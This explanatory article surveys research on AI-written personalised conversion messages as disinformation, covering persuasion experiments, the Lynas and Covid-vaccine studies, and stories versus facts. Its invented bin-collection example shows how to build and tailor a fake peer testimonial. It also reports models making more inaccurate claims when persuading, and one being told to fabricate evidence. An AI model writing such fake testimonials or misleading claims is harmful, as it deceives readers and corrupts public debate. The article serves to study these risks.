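# Personalised, emotional messages written by AI as a means of mass disinformation

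## What are personalised, emotional messages written by AI?

Personalised, emotional messages written by AI are short texts meant to change a reader's mind, in which a language model, the kind of software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, imitates an ordinary person talking about their own life. They might appear as forum comments, replies under news stories or private messages. A typical one reads, "I used to think as you do, then something happened, and now I see it differently." The message is disinformation if the sender knows its content is false. People worry about the use of such messages for mass disinformation because a model can cheaply write a new version for every reader.

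The technique also has respectable uses. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (Noels, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, lists systems that write vaccination appeals, stop-smoking messages and fundraising copy. Experiments have cast doubt on the common assumption that a moving personal story, fitted to its reader, persuades better than plain facts. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with almost 77,000 people in Britain, in which models instructed to supply facts and evidence were more persuasive than models instructed to tell stories.

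### The parts of a conversion message

A peer-style message sounds like an ordinary person similar to the reader, unlike a leaflet, which sounds like an institution. In a conversion message, the speaker claims to have changed their mind after holding the opposite view. The two often appear together, as in the invented example below.

Suppose a town plans to collect general rubbish every two weeks instead of every week, and food waste separately each week. The message is written for a parent of young children who opposes the plan. Its full text is in the middle column, read from top to bottom.

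| Part | Wording | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Shared starting point | "I signed the petition against the fortnightly bins. With three kids I couldn't see where two weeks of rubbish was going to go." | Puts the speaker on the reader's side, with the reader's own worry |
| Doubt | "Then one night I was squashing the bag down and noticed half of it was leftovers." | Opens a gap in the old view before anyone has argued against it |
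| Turning event | "In March I did my neighbour's bins while she was in hospital. She was on the trial, with the food caddy, and her big bin was never more than half full." | Gives the reason for changing as something the speaker saw |
| Feeling | "I felt a bit daft, after all the shouting I'd done." | Makes a change of mind look survivable |
| New view | "I'd give the new rounds a go now." | States the position the sender wants the reader to take |
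| Invitation | "If you're not sure, keep your food scraps separate for a week and see what's left." | Asks for something small |

This is also a two-sided message, meaning one that states the opposing case and then answers it. It starts with the worry about space and answers it with the neighbour's half-empty bin.

For a different reader, a retired man who lives alone in a flat and dreads the smell, two details change. The starting point becomes "There are twelve flats on our bin store and I could just imagine it by the second week." The turning event becomes "In March I stayed with my sister, whose block was on the trial, and with the food going out every week her bin store smelled better than ours." The other four parts can stay word for word. Changing a message to fit what the sender knows or guesses about its reader is called personalisation, or tailoring. Both versions use the same fact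 about the scheme, that the food goes out weekly, but put it in a different personal story.

### What can be false in such a message

The first version may contain nothing false if a real resident wrote it about her own neighbour, but three things could be false if a campaign had a model write it and posted it under a made-up name.

The first is the factual claim that a household on the trial only half fills its bin. Anyone can check this against the trial's figures, and it may well be true. The second is the author's identity, which is false if the message wasn't written by a parent of three. The third is the experience, which is fabricated if nobody looked after that neighbour's bins in March. An outsider would struggle to show this, since no public record covers one household's rubbish. Each part can be false when the others are true, as when a real resident invents a neighbour or a fake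 resident quotes a correct statistic. A fact-checker who examines only the factual claim will pass a message with a correct statistic even if its author and story are invented.

American consumer law makes similar distinctions for product reviews. According to *FTC Issues Final Rule on Consumer Reviews and Testimonials* (2024), a summary by the law firm Morgan Lewis, a Federal Trade Commission rule bars businesses from writing or selling reviews that materially misrepresent whether the reviewer exists, whether they used the product, or what their experience was like. The rule concerns businesses and their customers, so it doesn't cover a post about a council vote, but the same distinctions can be made about such a post.

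A language model has not lived through the everyday events it describes in the first person, so they are invented unless a human supplied them. It can still invent events when writing about a real person's life. In *Auditing the Synthetic Memoir* (2026), researchers had a model write first-person accounts of a real woman's past and checked each scene against her records. The model included unsupported scenes in 96.7% of the days it described, all in fluent, confident prose.

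The false identity also takes little effort, because readers assume that a human wrote the message. In *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025) asked participants to choose the most likely author of a message they had just read. Of those who had read AI-written text, 94.4% chose an option other than an AI program. But building a persona, an invented identity with traits and a life history, takes more than text. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) describes personas as combinations of identity cues that could make an account look like a member of the reader's own group.

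### Disinformation, persuasion and manipulation

Disinformation is false or misleading content that someone spreads knowing it to be false. The same content is misinformation when someone passes it on in good faith. The invented bin story, for example, is disinformation when the campaign posts it and misinformation when a parent who believes it forwards it to the school group. The Council of Europe's *Information Disorder* also requires that the person who spreads disinformation means to cause harm. That condition is harder to apply, because many people lie for causes they think are good and still mislead their readers.

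An influence operation is an organised attempt to shift opinion while hiding who is behind it. Brookings' *Adding a D to the ABC disinformation framework* describes a scheme, proposed in 2019 by Camille François of the network-analysis company Graphika, that considers manipulative actors, deceptive behaviour and harmful content separately. Under this scheme, a peer-style message whose content looks harmless can still be part of an influence operation because of who is behind it and how they behave. For example, praise for a food caddy from two hundred fake parents is deceptive even if the caddy is excellent.

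Persuasion is the broadest of these terms. Noels and colleagues define it as an intentional attempt to change someone's attitudes, beliefs or behaviour in a specified direction. *Artificial Influence* (Burtell and Woodside, 2023) defines AI persuasion without requiring intent, because a chatbot can shift beliefs that its designers never meant to affect. The difference hardly matters for disinformation, where a person deliberately uses the model to influence others.

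The definition of manipulation is contested. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) treats manipulation as persuasion that bypasses a person's capacity to reason, and deception, the deliberate causing of false beliefs, as a special case of manipulation. The paper contrasts manipulation with rational persuasion, which offers relevant facts and sound reasons and leaves the person free to weigh them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) draws much the same contrast but adds that researchers disagree about where the line falls.

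A message can appeal to emotion without being manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) gives the example of a graphic picture of what smoking does to people, which appeals to the feelings but is not obviously manipulative, even when it teaches the viewer nothing new. The entry sorts most theories of manipulation into three families, which define it as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure. The bin message puts hardly any pressure on anyone, and its one emotional line, about feeling daft, would be unobjectionable from a real resident. From an invented one it is trickery, because the reader mistakes the speaker for a witness. It also fits a version of the bypassing theory that defines manipulation as hidden influence, since the reader does not know that the message comes from a campaign. The objection to such messages is therefore mostly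 that the speaker and the experience are false, and much less that the messages are moving.

### Why a language model makes this cheap

People have long written fake testimonials. Each one took time to write, and adapting it for another reader took more time.

A language model learns which words tend to follow which by training on a vast amount of text. In the process it learns the styles of particular speakers and settings, so it can write like a parent on a local forum or like a council officer. Noels and colleagues cite research in which added detail, expressions of uncertainty, and a simulated personal tone and feelings made AI-written misinformation more credible.

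The model also accepts a description of the reader as input. Once the description includes the flat and the worry about smell, the model changes the two details in the bin message without further work by a human writer. Burtell and Woodside compare this with celebrity advertising, where a company cannot film hundreds of separate advertisements to suit each customer, a limit that software does not have.

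Finally, a model can reword the same message any number of times. In the survey experiments in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, each person received a slightly different text with the same basic content, aim and tone, so that the results would not depend on the wording of a single text. In a campaign, rewording lets many accounts post the same message without repeating identical slogans. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025) contrasts simple botnets, which simulate agreement by repeating messages, with groups of AI agents that could simulate it far more adaptively.

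Cheap text is only part of a campaign, however. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* notes that experiments have produced political content at low cost with models running on local machines, but that these results do not establish the cost of a complete influence operation. An operation also needs accounts, an audience and, in that paper's judgement, people with real local networks.

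### How researchers measure persuasion

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether the bin message works. She recruits 2,000 residents and asks how far each agrees, from 0 to 100, that the town should adopt the new rounds. A computer picks half of them at random to read the message, and the other half, the control group, read something irrelevant. Then she asks again. Because chance alone decided who read what, the two groups should be alike on average in every other respect, and anything else that moves opinion that day should move both. The persuasive effect is the difference between two averages:

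*persuasive effect = average answer of the message group − average answer of the control group*

If the message group finishes at 46 and the control group at 42, the effect is 4 percentage points on the agreement scale.

Bai and colleagues ran this kind of experiment with 4,829 Americans in late 2022. Some read a policy argument written by a language model, while the control group read a neutral text on, for example, the history of skiing. The models' arguments moved support for the policy by about 2 to 4 points on a scale from 0 to 100, and arguments by ordinary people did about as well. The models were GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, both now very old.

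Those were static messages, which a person reads once without replying. Many of the larger figures in this field come from conversations and can't be assumed to hold for static messages. Hackenburg and colleagues found a conversation 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message with one model and 52% more with another, although Noels and colleagues list other experiments that found no advantage for conversation. Most studies measure persuasion within minutes, but Hackenburg and colleagues also measured it after a month and found that between 36% and 42% of the original effect remained.

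A 7-point average shift on an agreement scale is most commonly misread as 7% of people switching sides. The average shift alone does not determine how many people switched. Suppose there are a hundred people, and anyone above 50 counts as a supporter. The average rises by 7 in each of the following cases. If everyone moves from 40 to 47, nobody switches. If ten people move from 15 to 85 and the other ninety stay put, ten switch. If everyone moves from 47 to 54, all hundred switch.

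For that reason, some studies also ask a yes-or-no question, where one percentage point does mean one person in a hundred. In an experiment before the 2024 US presidential election, a chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point preference scale, according to AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*. Among everyone who talked to that chatbot, the share who said they would vote for Harris rose by 2.1 percentage points, according to the supplement to the original study, *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025).

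Measuring opinion as yes or no can also make an effect look larger. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) report that a single openly persuasive conversation about universal basic income, a regular state payment to everybody, moved opinion by 0.49 points on a five-point scale and support for a specific payment of $1,500 a month by 21 percentage points. The second figure sounds far more dramatic, but they counted "neutral" as a no, so a person who moved from neutral to mild support counted as a full change from no to yes.

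Their third unit was the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely people's answers are spread. Dividing a shift by the SD lets researchers compare studies that used different scales. Here the half-point shift was 0.36 SD, so one SD was about 1.4 points on the five-point scale. The more closely people agreed with each other to begin with, the more SDs a half-point shift would equal.

Experiments in this field usually pay participants to read or chat, so they measure what a message does once it has somebody's attention, which a stray comment under a news story may never get. A change of opinion also may not lead to action. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had models urge people to sign real petitions, which raised signing by 19.7 percentage points in the second of two experiments. But the chatbot versions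 that changed opinions more did not reliably gain more signatures. Across conditions, the correlation between the two effects was 0.05 in one experiment and 0.18 in the other, neither distinguishable from zero.

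## Why might a story of changing one's mind persuade?

The parent in the bin message first tells readers that she signed the petition against the new collection rounds, then argues for them. The message therefore opens with the view that the campaign wants to defeat. Lyons, Hasell and colleagues (2019), in *Conversion Messages and Attitude Change*, trace this device to Puritan churches, where people who wanted to join had to tell the congregation how they had been transformed. They also mention a 1964 advertisement for US president Lyndon Johnson in which an actor explained his defection from the Republicans. They found that the power of such stories was widely assumed, but that surprisingly few experiments had tested it.

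### What might make a convert persuasive

Researchers have proposed several explanations. More than one could be true, but they predict different things.

A convert may seem to have no ulterior motive. Hovland and Weiss (1951) discuss the hypothesis that listeners who suspect a speaker's motives discount the message at first, but may accept it later, after forgetting who delivered it. A council officer who praises the new rounds has a job to defend, while a resident who signed the petition has no obvious reason to praise them. If trust explains the effect, readers should rate a convert as more honest than an ordinary advocate, and her change of sides should persuade them even if her reasons are weak.

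People may also believe a convert because changing sides can hurt her. She admits a mistake in public and may lose friends or income by leaving her former allies, so listeners infer that she means what she says. Lyons and colleagues cite research in which politicians who damaged their own party gained credibility with listeners of every political leaning. They also cite a 1973 experiment by Dutton, in which "maverick" speakers who had given up a comfortable position seemed more trustworthy and changed more opinions than speakers who kept to their organisation's line. If this explanation is right, speakers with more to lose should be more persuasive. An invented resident has nothing to lose, so a fake conversion can only work this way if readers believe the resident took a real risk.

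A change of mind also makes people wonder what caused it. In Reich and Tormala's *When Contradictions Foster Persuasion* (2013), a source who contradicted an earlier opinion was more persuasive if the new opinion came with strong arguments, because people assumed that the source had thought harder or learned something. Weak arguments shrank the advantage or reversed it. The advantage also appeared only when both opinions came from one source and people trusted that source. Readers start with no such trust in an anonymous commenter, and they have only the commenter's word for the earlier opinion.

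A story of changing one's mind might also persuade because the speaker once shared the reader's view, which is the similarity most relevant to the argument. Alsan and Eichmeyer (2021) tested different senders of vaccination messages on Black and White American men without a college education. Laypeople promoted vaccination better than experts did, especially among the men least willing to be vaccinated. The experiment did not test whether it helps for the sender to have changed sides, but it suggests why a peer might persuade people whom a doctor would not. If similarity explains why conversion messages persuade, they should work best on readers who still hold the speaker's old view and have little effect on everyone else.

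The remaining explanations concern the message more than the speaker. Most conversion messages, including the one about bins, are also two-sided. Lyons and colleagues summarise earlier reviews, which found that such messages make the arguments look stronger, leave readers with fewer counterarguments and persuade more than one-sided messages. If this is the whole explanation, a lifelong supporter of the new rounds who answered the worry about space equally well would be as persuasive as a convert.

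A story may meet less resistance than a lecture. People often push back when they feel they are being told what to think, which psychologists call reactance. Sukalla, Wagner and Rackow explain in *Dispelling Fears and Myths of Organ Donation* (2017) that readers absorbed in a story, a state known as narrative transportation, may have little attention or motivation left for arguing with it. If so, a change of mind told as a story should persuade much more than a plain list of old and new opinions.

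### The Mark Lynas experiment

Mark Lynas is a British environmental writer who helped lead the campaign against genetically modified (GM) crops. He announced in a talk at the 2013 Oxford Farming Conference that he now supported them. In spring 2017, Lyons and colleagues showed 727 American adults one of three video clips from that talk.

In the 90-second advocacy clip, Lynas made four points in favour of GM crops: they need less insecticide, they bring billions of dollars to farmers in developing countries, farmers want them enough to pirate them, and the technology is safer and more precise than conventional breeding. In the brief conversion clip, which lasted 83 seconds, he made the same four points but presented each as the correction of something he used to believe. For example, he had assumed that GM crops would increase the use of chemicals. In the long conversion clip, which lasted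 3 minutes 15 seconds, he also explained how he changed his mind. He had noticed that his movement was rejecting science while he was defending it in the argument over climate change, and he then read the research.

Viewers then answered five questions about GM food, such as whether they would be comfortable eating it and whether they would support a ban on growing it. Afterwards they rated Lynas's credibility and the strength of his four arguments on seven-point scales.

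Both conversion clips raised the rating of the arguments by about 0.28 points compared with the advocacy clip. Lynas's own credibility rose by only 0.02 points with the brief clip and 0.13 with the long one, and neither increase was distinguishable from zero. Viewers of the conversion clips also gave him no more credit for thinking carefully or gathering new information. Lyons and colleagues therefore credit argument strength and reject costly signalling, which predicts that viewers would trust him more for making a sacrifice. The long clip did no better than the brief one, so the account of how he changed his mind had no measurable additional effect.

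*Can a Critic Who Becomes a Believer Sway Others*, an announcement from the Annenberg Public Policy Center, the institute behind the study, states that both conversion clips influenced viewers more than plain advocacy. The paper's numbers support a more cautious claim. Explaining why requires distinguishing three kinds of effect.

The *total effect* is the simple difference in attitude between two groups. The *indirect effect* is the part that statistically runs through some intermediate step, here the rating of the arguments. The *direct effect* is whatever remains:

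*total effect = indirect effect + direct effect*

In the main analysis of 597 people, a conversion clip raised the argument rating by 0.28, and each extra point on that rating went with an attitude 0.53 higher on the combined scale. Multiplying the two gives an indirect effect of 0.15, or about 0.2 SD, which was clearly distinguishable from zero. The direct effects were slightly negative, at −0.06 for the brief clip and −0.02 for the long one, and could easily be due to chance. The paper doesn't report total effects, but adding the direct and indirect effects gives roughly 0.08 (0.11 SD) for the brief clip and 0.13 (0.17 SD) for the long one.

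Those are small differences for a study of this size. By a standard rule of thumb, an experiment needs about 16/*d*² people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of *d* standard deviations. With about 200 people per clip, *d* is 0.28. A real advantage of the size observed could therefore easily go undetected, and chance could also produce an apparent advantage of that size. The results favour the conversion clips but are not conclusive.

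The case for argument strength has weaknesses too. Viewers gave their opinions on GM food before they rated the arguments, so some may have rated the arguments highly because they had just said they were in favour. The two measures also overlap, since viewers rated whether each point "helped me feel confident about GM crops", which is close to stating an attitude.

The ratings are also weaker evidence against costly signalling than they appear. When the researchers asked whether Lynas had changed his mind, 54% of the people who had seen plain advocacy said yes, compared with just over 90% in the other two groups. The title card in every clip named his books on climate change, so an environmentalist supporting GM crops may have looked like a convert whatever he said. If more than half of the comparison group already thought he had changed his mind, any gain in trust would be hard to detect.

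There was little evidence that viewers were persuaded because they saw the speaker as similar to themselves. The story's indirect effect through argument strength was no stronger among environmentalists, the group to which Lynas belongs, than among other viewers. But most viewers had no great stake in the subject. Only 18.6% rated it very or extremely important, and 8.1% reported knowing a lot about it.

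### Stories from people who came round to the Covid-19 vaccine

Vaccination is a harder test because many people held firm views and had a decision to make. Jeff Conlin of the University of Kansas led two experiments on it in the United States.

For *Facing the Strain* (2022), Conlin, Baker and colleagues collected data in late 2020 and early 2021, just before the Covid-19 vaccines became available to the general public. Each participant read one of three conversion messages or one of three one-sided messages in favour of vaccination. The University of Kansas' *Study finds conversion messages effective in reaching vaccine-hesitant populations* describes the conversion story, in which a person called Jamie is wary of the vaccine, hears from a brother-in-law who is a doctor that it is safe and effective, and decides to have it.

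Among vaccine-hesitant participants, Jamie's story improved both attitudes and intentions more than the one-sided messages did. For those who had been most hesitant beforehand, the story appeared to improve attitudes through the speaker's credibility, a mechanism that Lyons and colleagues had ruled out for Lynas. For the less hesitant, it appeared to work through counterarguing, the objections readers raise in their own heads.

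In the second experiment of *Re-Routing Persuasion*, Conlin, Kumble and colleagues (2024) recruited only unvaccinated people, who by then had turned down many chances to get the vaccine. According to the University of Kansas' *Study shows narrative conversion messages boost attitudes about COVID vaccinations*, the speaker in the conversion messages had resisted the vaccine and changed their mind after catching Covid. The speaker in the advocacy messages had also caught Covid, but had always intended to get vaccinated afterwards.

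The conversion messages produced more favourable attitudes to the vaccine but did not lower average resistance to having it, the outcome a health campaign would care about most. The researchers report only an indirect reduction, in which readers saw the convert as similar to themselves, then judged the argument stronger, then thought better of the vaccine, and then reported less resistance. An indirect effect can be statistically significant, meaning unlikely to arise by chance, even when the two groups do not differ in average resistance. It describes how the message may have worked on some readers, but isn't evidence that readers as a whole became more willing to have the vaccine.

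Among people with stronger doubts about vaccines in general, similarity to the speaker was linked to seeing the argument as stronger, which was linked to lower resistance. Less hesitant people seemed to judge the argument without regard to similarity, and the indirect effect on their resistance was not significant. This fits the prediction that a convert is most persuasive to readers who hold the view the convert has left. In Conlin's words, the speaker's former beliefs "should overlap with current beliefs held by the target audience."

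Conversion messages changed attitudes more than one-sided advocacy in both vaccine experiments, but the explanation has varied. Argument strength explained the effect for Lynas, credibility explained it for the most hesitant readers of Jamie's story, and similarity to the speaker was the leading explanation among the unvaccinated. This may be partly because a reader who likes a message tends to rate the speaker as honest and similar and the argument as strong, all at once. The researchers randomly assigned the messages but couldn't randomly assign those ratings, so it is hard to tell from the data which came first.

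A conversion message may also do better than one-sided advocacy only because the advocacy is ineffective. Kachurka, Krawczyk and Rachubik (2021), in *Persuasive Messages Will Not Increase COVID-19 Vaccine Acceptance*, gave almost 6,000 Polish adults various standard arguments for the vaccine and found that they made no difference. If advocacy has no effect, a conversion message needs only a slight effect to beat it, and if advocacy irritates people, a conversion message could win by irritating them less. The Lynas experiment had no group that saw an irrelevant clip, so we can't tell whether any of its three clips improved opinions of GM food.

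Personal stories do not always help. The data consultancy Civis Analytics (2021) tested messages about the Covid-19 vaccines and found that one labelled "Personal Story" made people less likely to get vaccinated. However, Civis classed it as a fear-based message, which differs from a story about changing sides.

### Is it the convert or the answer?

Each of these comparisons changes two things at once. The advocate has always been in favour and leaves the objections out, while the convert has changed sides and answers them. When the convert is more persuasive, either difference could explain why.

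An experiment could separate them by testing all four combinations, shown here with the bins.

| | Leaves the objection out | States the objection and answers it |
|---|---|---|
| **Always in favour** | "I've always liked the idea of the new rounds. The food waste goes out every week." | "I've always liked the idea of the new rounds. People worry that two weeks of rubbish won't fit, but with the food going out every week, the bins on the trial were half empty." |
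| **Changed her mind** | "I was against the new rounds and now I'm for them. The food waste goes out every week." | "I was against the new rounds because I thought two weeks of rubbish wouldn't fit. But with the food going out every week, the bins on the trial were half empty, and now I'm for them." |

The difference between the rows measures the effect of changing sides, and the difference between the columns measures the effect of answering the objection. If a convert's answer is more persuasive than anyone else's, the bottom right message will have a larger effect than the two separate effects added together. The researchers would need to pad the shorter messages to equal length, and a fifth group should read something irrelevant. Lyons and colleagues and both Conlin teams compared only the top left and bottom right messages.

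By the same rule of thumb, the full experiment would need about 1,600 people in each row, or 3,200 in all, to detect a gap of 0.1 SD between the rows, not counting the fifth group.

*The convert as a credible communicator* (Levine and Valle, 1975) already used part of this design, holding the text fixed and changing only the speaker. Participants rated a message against alcohol as more persuasive when it came from a former alcoholic than from a lifelong teetotaller. Two-sidedness can't explain the difference, because the words were identical. The former alcoholic was more persuasive still when he spoke in the first person. He was also more persuasive when he had once drunk far more than the participant than when he had drunk about the same amount, which is hard to reconcile with the similarity explanation.

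There are two reasons to be cautious about this result. People rated how persuasive the message was, which doesn't show that it changed their own opinions. And a former alcoholic knows things about drinking that a teetotaller doesn't, so the message may have been more persuasive because of the speaker's experience, not the change of mind. A parent who has changed her mind about bins has much less of this authority.

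Other experiments have tested answers to objections without involving a convert. Sukalla and colleagues added information addressing specific fears and myths to a story about organ donation for some of their 308 participants. This reduced reactance and left people less torn about donating. *A field test of empathetic refutational and motivational interviewing* (2025) studied conversations between general practitioners in Romania and 334 vaccine-hesitant patients. Patients' attitudes improved more when their doctors had been trained to acknowledge a concern and then refute it than when their doctors had no training. However, doctors trained in motivational interviewing, another conversational technique, got a larger share of patients to book an appointment. None of the doctors needed to have once opposed vaccines, so answering objections can evidently help without a conversion, at least in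 a conversation with a doctor.

A thesis by Alayoubi (2025), *How Do Conversion Narratives Affect Attitudes and Intentions to Support Organ Donations*, comes closest to testing the story itself. Participants read either a story or a non-story text, each with or without a conversion, and a fifth group served as a control. Stories improved attitudes and intentions, mainly through transportation and reduced counterarguing, but the thesis reports no comparable gain from conversion. Identification with the speaker did not explain the results, nor did deeper thinking about the message, the process Lyons and colleagues had inferred from their argument ratings. The design also combines conversion with two-sidedness, so it can't separate their effects.

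### Converts in the other direction

Lynas moved towards the scientific consensus, and so did the speakers in Conlin's vaccine messages. A disinformation campaign may want the opposite story, such as that of a mother who used to vaccinate her children and now regrets it. Lyons and colleagues warn that such messages could be used to undermine public understanding of science, but they add that a story of moving away from the consensus might work differently from the one they tested.

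How persuasive she is should depend on which explanation is right. If trust or social cost explains the effect, she should persuade about as well as a former refuser, provided that people believe in her. If similarity explains it, she should appeal most to parents who have vaccinated their children and feel uneasy about it, and least to committed opponents, who never shared her old view. If argument strength explains it, her success depends on how good her reasons look to a layperson. Reich and Tormala's results suggest that a speaker who gives poor reasons for changing her mind can be less persuasive than if she had never mentioned the change. A campaign willing to lie can invent a better reason than an honest opponent of vaccines could find in the existing evidence.

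## Do personal stories and emotion persuade more than facts?

Conversion messages are usually stories, and they are thought to be persuasive partly because of a wider belief that stories persuade better than figures. Researchers have tested that belief for decades with messages written by people, and which did better has depended on whether they measured beliefs, intentions, memory or respect. In the largest set of experiments with messages written by AI, facts did better. But the participants knew they might be talking to a machine, which has no personal experiences to tell stories about.

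### Stories and statistics written by people

The psychologists Melanie Green and Timothy Brock made narrative transportation measurable with a 15-item questionnaire in *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives* (2000). Transported readers picture the events of a story, feel for its characters and lose track of the room around them. In one of the stories Green and Brock used, a psychiatric patient kills a little girl in a shopping mall. The more absorbed readers were, the closer their beliefs afterwards were to the ones the story implied, such as that psychiatric patients need tighter supervision. Absorbed readers also marked fewer passages as ringing false, and it made little difference whether the researchers had labelled the story as fact or fiction.

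Green and Brock's study doesn't show that stories persuade more than facts, because it mostly compared more absorbed readers with less absorbed ones. Someone who already worries about psychiatric patients may also find a story about them more gripping. To compare stories with facts, an experiment has to give some people a story and others the figures.

Many experiments have compared the persuasiveness of stories and statistics, and three meta-analyses, which combine the results of earlier studies, disagree. *Comparing the Persuasiveness of Narrative and Statistical Evidence Using Meta-Analysis* (Mike Allen and Raymond Preiss, 1997) pooled 15 investigations and found a small advantage for statistics. *The Differential Impact of Statistical and Narrative Evidence on Beliefs, Attitude, and Intention* (Zebregs, van den Putte and colleagues, 2015) found that statistics had more influence on people's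 beliefs and attitudes, while stories had more influence on what they intended to do. That is plausible for health, the subject of the review, because a smoker can accept every figure about lung cancer and still have no plan to stop.

*When Poignant Stories Outweigh Cold Hard Facts* (Freling, Yang and colleagues, 2020) draws on 61 studies to examine when anecdotes persuade more than statistics. Anecdotes persuaded more when people were emotionally engaged, as with a severe threat, a health problem or a decision about themselves, and statistics persuaded more when people were less engaged. This suggests that a story about a child would work better than figures in a campaign to frighten parents about a vaccine, while figures would work better in a campaign about fortnightly bin collections.

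These findings all concern opinions measured soon after reading, so they don't show whether the effects of stories and facts fade at different rates. *Stories, Statistics, and Memory* (2024), by the economists Thomas Graeber, Christopher Roth and Florian Zimmermann, tested this over one day. Participants received either a statistic about a product's reviews or a single review that told a story, then estimated how many of the reviews were positive. After a day, the statistic's effect on their beliefs had faded by 73% and the story's by 32%. At those rates, a statistic would need about two and a half times the initial effect of a story to match it the next day.

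Stories also affect how people see the speaker. *Personal Experiences Bridge Moral and Political Divides Better than Facts* (Kubin, Puryear and colleagues, 2021) reports 15 studies. People respected a political opponent more, and thought the opponent more rational, when the opponent supported a view with a personal experience instead of facts. Experiences of harm had the largest effect. But the outcome was respect, and people can respect an opponent more while disagreeing just as much.

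### Eight strategies for an AI persuader

The largest test of these ideas with AI is the *Levers* study, three experiments that Hackenburg and colleagues ran with 76,977 British adults between December 2024 and May 2025. The experiments covered 707 political positions, balanced between left and right, on subjects from health care to national security. Each participant rated their agreement with three statements about one issue from 0 to 100 and explained their view in writing. Most then talked to one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them of a set position, and rated the statements again. The control group had no persuasive conversation. Participants could stop after two turns and still be paid, but the conversations lasted seven turns and nine minutes on average.

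Each model received one of eight instructions, chosen at random. The table gives an invented line for each strategy, again about the bins, and shows how many points the strategy gained over a basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible.

| Strategy | What the model does | Invented example | Gain over basic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Supplies many facts and pieces of evidence | "On the trial streets, the average general bin was half full after two weeks." | 2.29 |
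| Storytelling | Shares personal experiences and builds a narrative | "Every Thursday night she squashed the bag down, and every Thursday it split." | 1.37 at most |
| Norms | Shows that other people agree, especially similar people | "Most parents on the trial want to keep the new rounds." | 1.37 at most |
| Debate | Borrows techniques from speeches in Parliament | "I ask the doubters one question: what is actually in your bin?" | 1.37 at most |
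| Free choice | Uses any of the other strategies, or none | Any of these | 1.37 at most |
| Moral reframing | Ties the position to the person's own moral values | "You were brought up not to waste food." | Below zero |
| Deep canvassing | Draws out the person's views at length before arguing | "What worries you most about the change?" | Below zero |
| Basic | Follows no particular strategy | | 0 |

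Telling the model to concentrate on facts worked best. It moved opinion by 10.60 points relative to the control group, compared with 8.34 for the basic instruction, an improvement of 27%. The second-best strategy gained 1.37 points over the basic instruction, so storytelling gained at most that much and trailed information by at least 0.9 points. Moral reframing and deep canvassing, which are well regarded among campaigners, did worse than using no strategy. A model free to mix all the strategies also did worse than one told to concentrate on facts.

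These results bear on an old argument in political psychology. Theories of motivated reasoning hold that people protect their group's views and resist unwelcome evidence, which is a reason to appeal to identity, values and stories instead. Hackenburg and colleagues side with researchers who think new information is one of the main ways to change people's political opinions, even when it goes against their loyalties. They caution that their result applies only to these strategies as current AI carries them out. Stories might persuade more if they were told better.

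### Why information might have won

The researchers measured information density, the number of checkable factual claims in a conversation. A language model counted the claims, and its counts closely matched those of professional fact-checkers on a sample of messages (correlation 0.87). Strategies that produced more claims tended to persuade more, and each additional claim was associated with 0.30 points more opinion change. The correlation between density and persuasion across the strategies was 0.77, but this estimate is very uncertain because there were only eight strategies to compare (95% interval 0.09 to 0.99).

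Other comparisons in the study also link more information with greater persuasion. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation when told to use information, and fewer than ten when given other instructions. It was also the most persuasive model. Across every combination of model, training and instruction, information density accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect that the experimental conditions could explain. Participants' ratings of how much they had learned showed a similar pattern.

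The facts may have been only part of the reason. The researchers randomly assigned the instructions, not the number of claims, and an instruction to supply evidence may also make a model sound more confident or serious. A participant might also be impressed by 25 claims without taking in any of them.

The extra claims were also less accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues had a second model with access to web search score each of 466,769 claims from 0 to 100, and counted a score above 50 as accurate. Overall, 81% of claims met that threshold. But when the March 2025 GPT-4o followed the information instruction, its share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. GPT-4.5 fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another. The number of claims also rose, so the number of inaccurate ones rose much faster than the drop in accuracy alone would cause. For example, ten claims at 78%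 accuracy include about two inaccurate ones, and 25 claims at 62% include nine or ten.

The inaccuracy looks like a by-product of producing so many claims. After adjusting for the total number of claims, the researchers found no sign that inaccurate ones made the models more persuasive. They also told one model to make up its evidence. It was 0.73 points less persuasive than with the ordinary information instruction, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This was a weak test of lying because the instruction to fabricate raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

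### The other levers

The researchers varied several things besides the strategy. Larger models were somewhat more persuasive, by 1.59 points for each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them. Later training could matter more, since two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size, released seven months apart, differed by 3.50 points. Giving the model details about the participant added 0.43 points.

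The researchers also trained a separate model to predict which of at least a dozen possible replies would change a person's mind most, and had the chatbot send that reply. This added 2.32 points to the effect of models that anyone can download, but much less to that of the leading commercial ones. With the predictor, a model small enough for a laptop rose from about 6 points to about 9, matching a commercial version of GPT-4o. A campaign with enough data on earlier conversations to train such a predictor would therefore not need access to a leading company's model. The selected replies again tended to contain more claims and fewer accurate ones.

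The most persuasive combinations of all these features had an average effect of 15.9 points, and 26.1 points among people who had disagreed with the position beforehand. Those conversations averaged 22.5 claims, of which 30% were inaccurate.

For disinformation on social media, the most relevant comparison is probably between conversations and static messages. Hackenburg and colleagues found that reading a 200-word message by GPT-4o once moved opinion by 6.1 points, and one by GPT-4.5 moved it by 6.9. Conversations added another 2.94 and 3.60 points, respectively. (The paper puts the first of these gains at 41%, but its own point figures give about 48%.) So a short text achieved roughly two thirds of the effect of a conversation, in a small fraction of the time. However, the paper compared the eight strategies only in conversations, so it doesn't show whether facts also beat stories in a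 200-word text.

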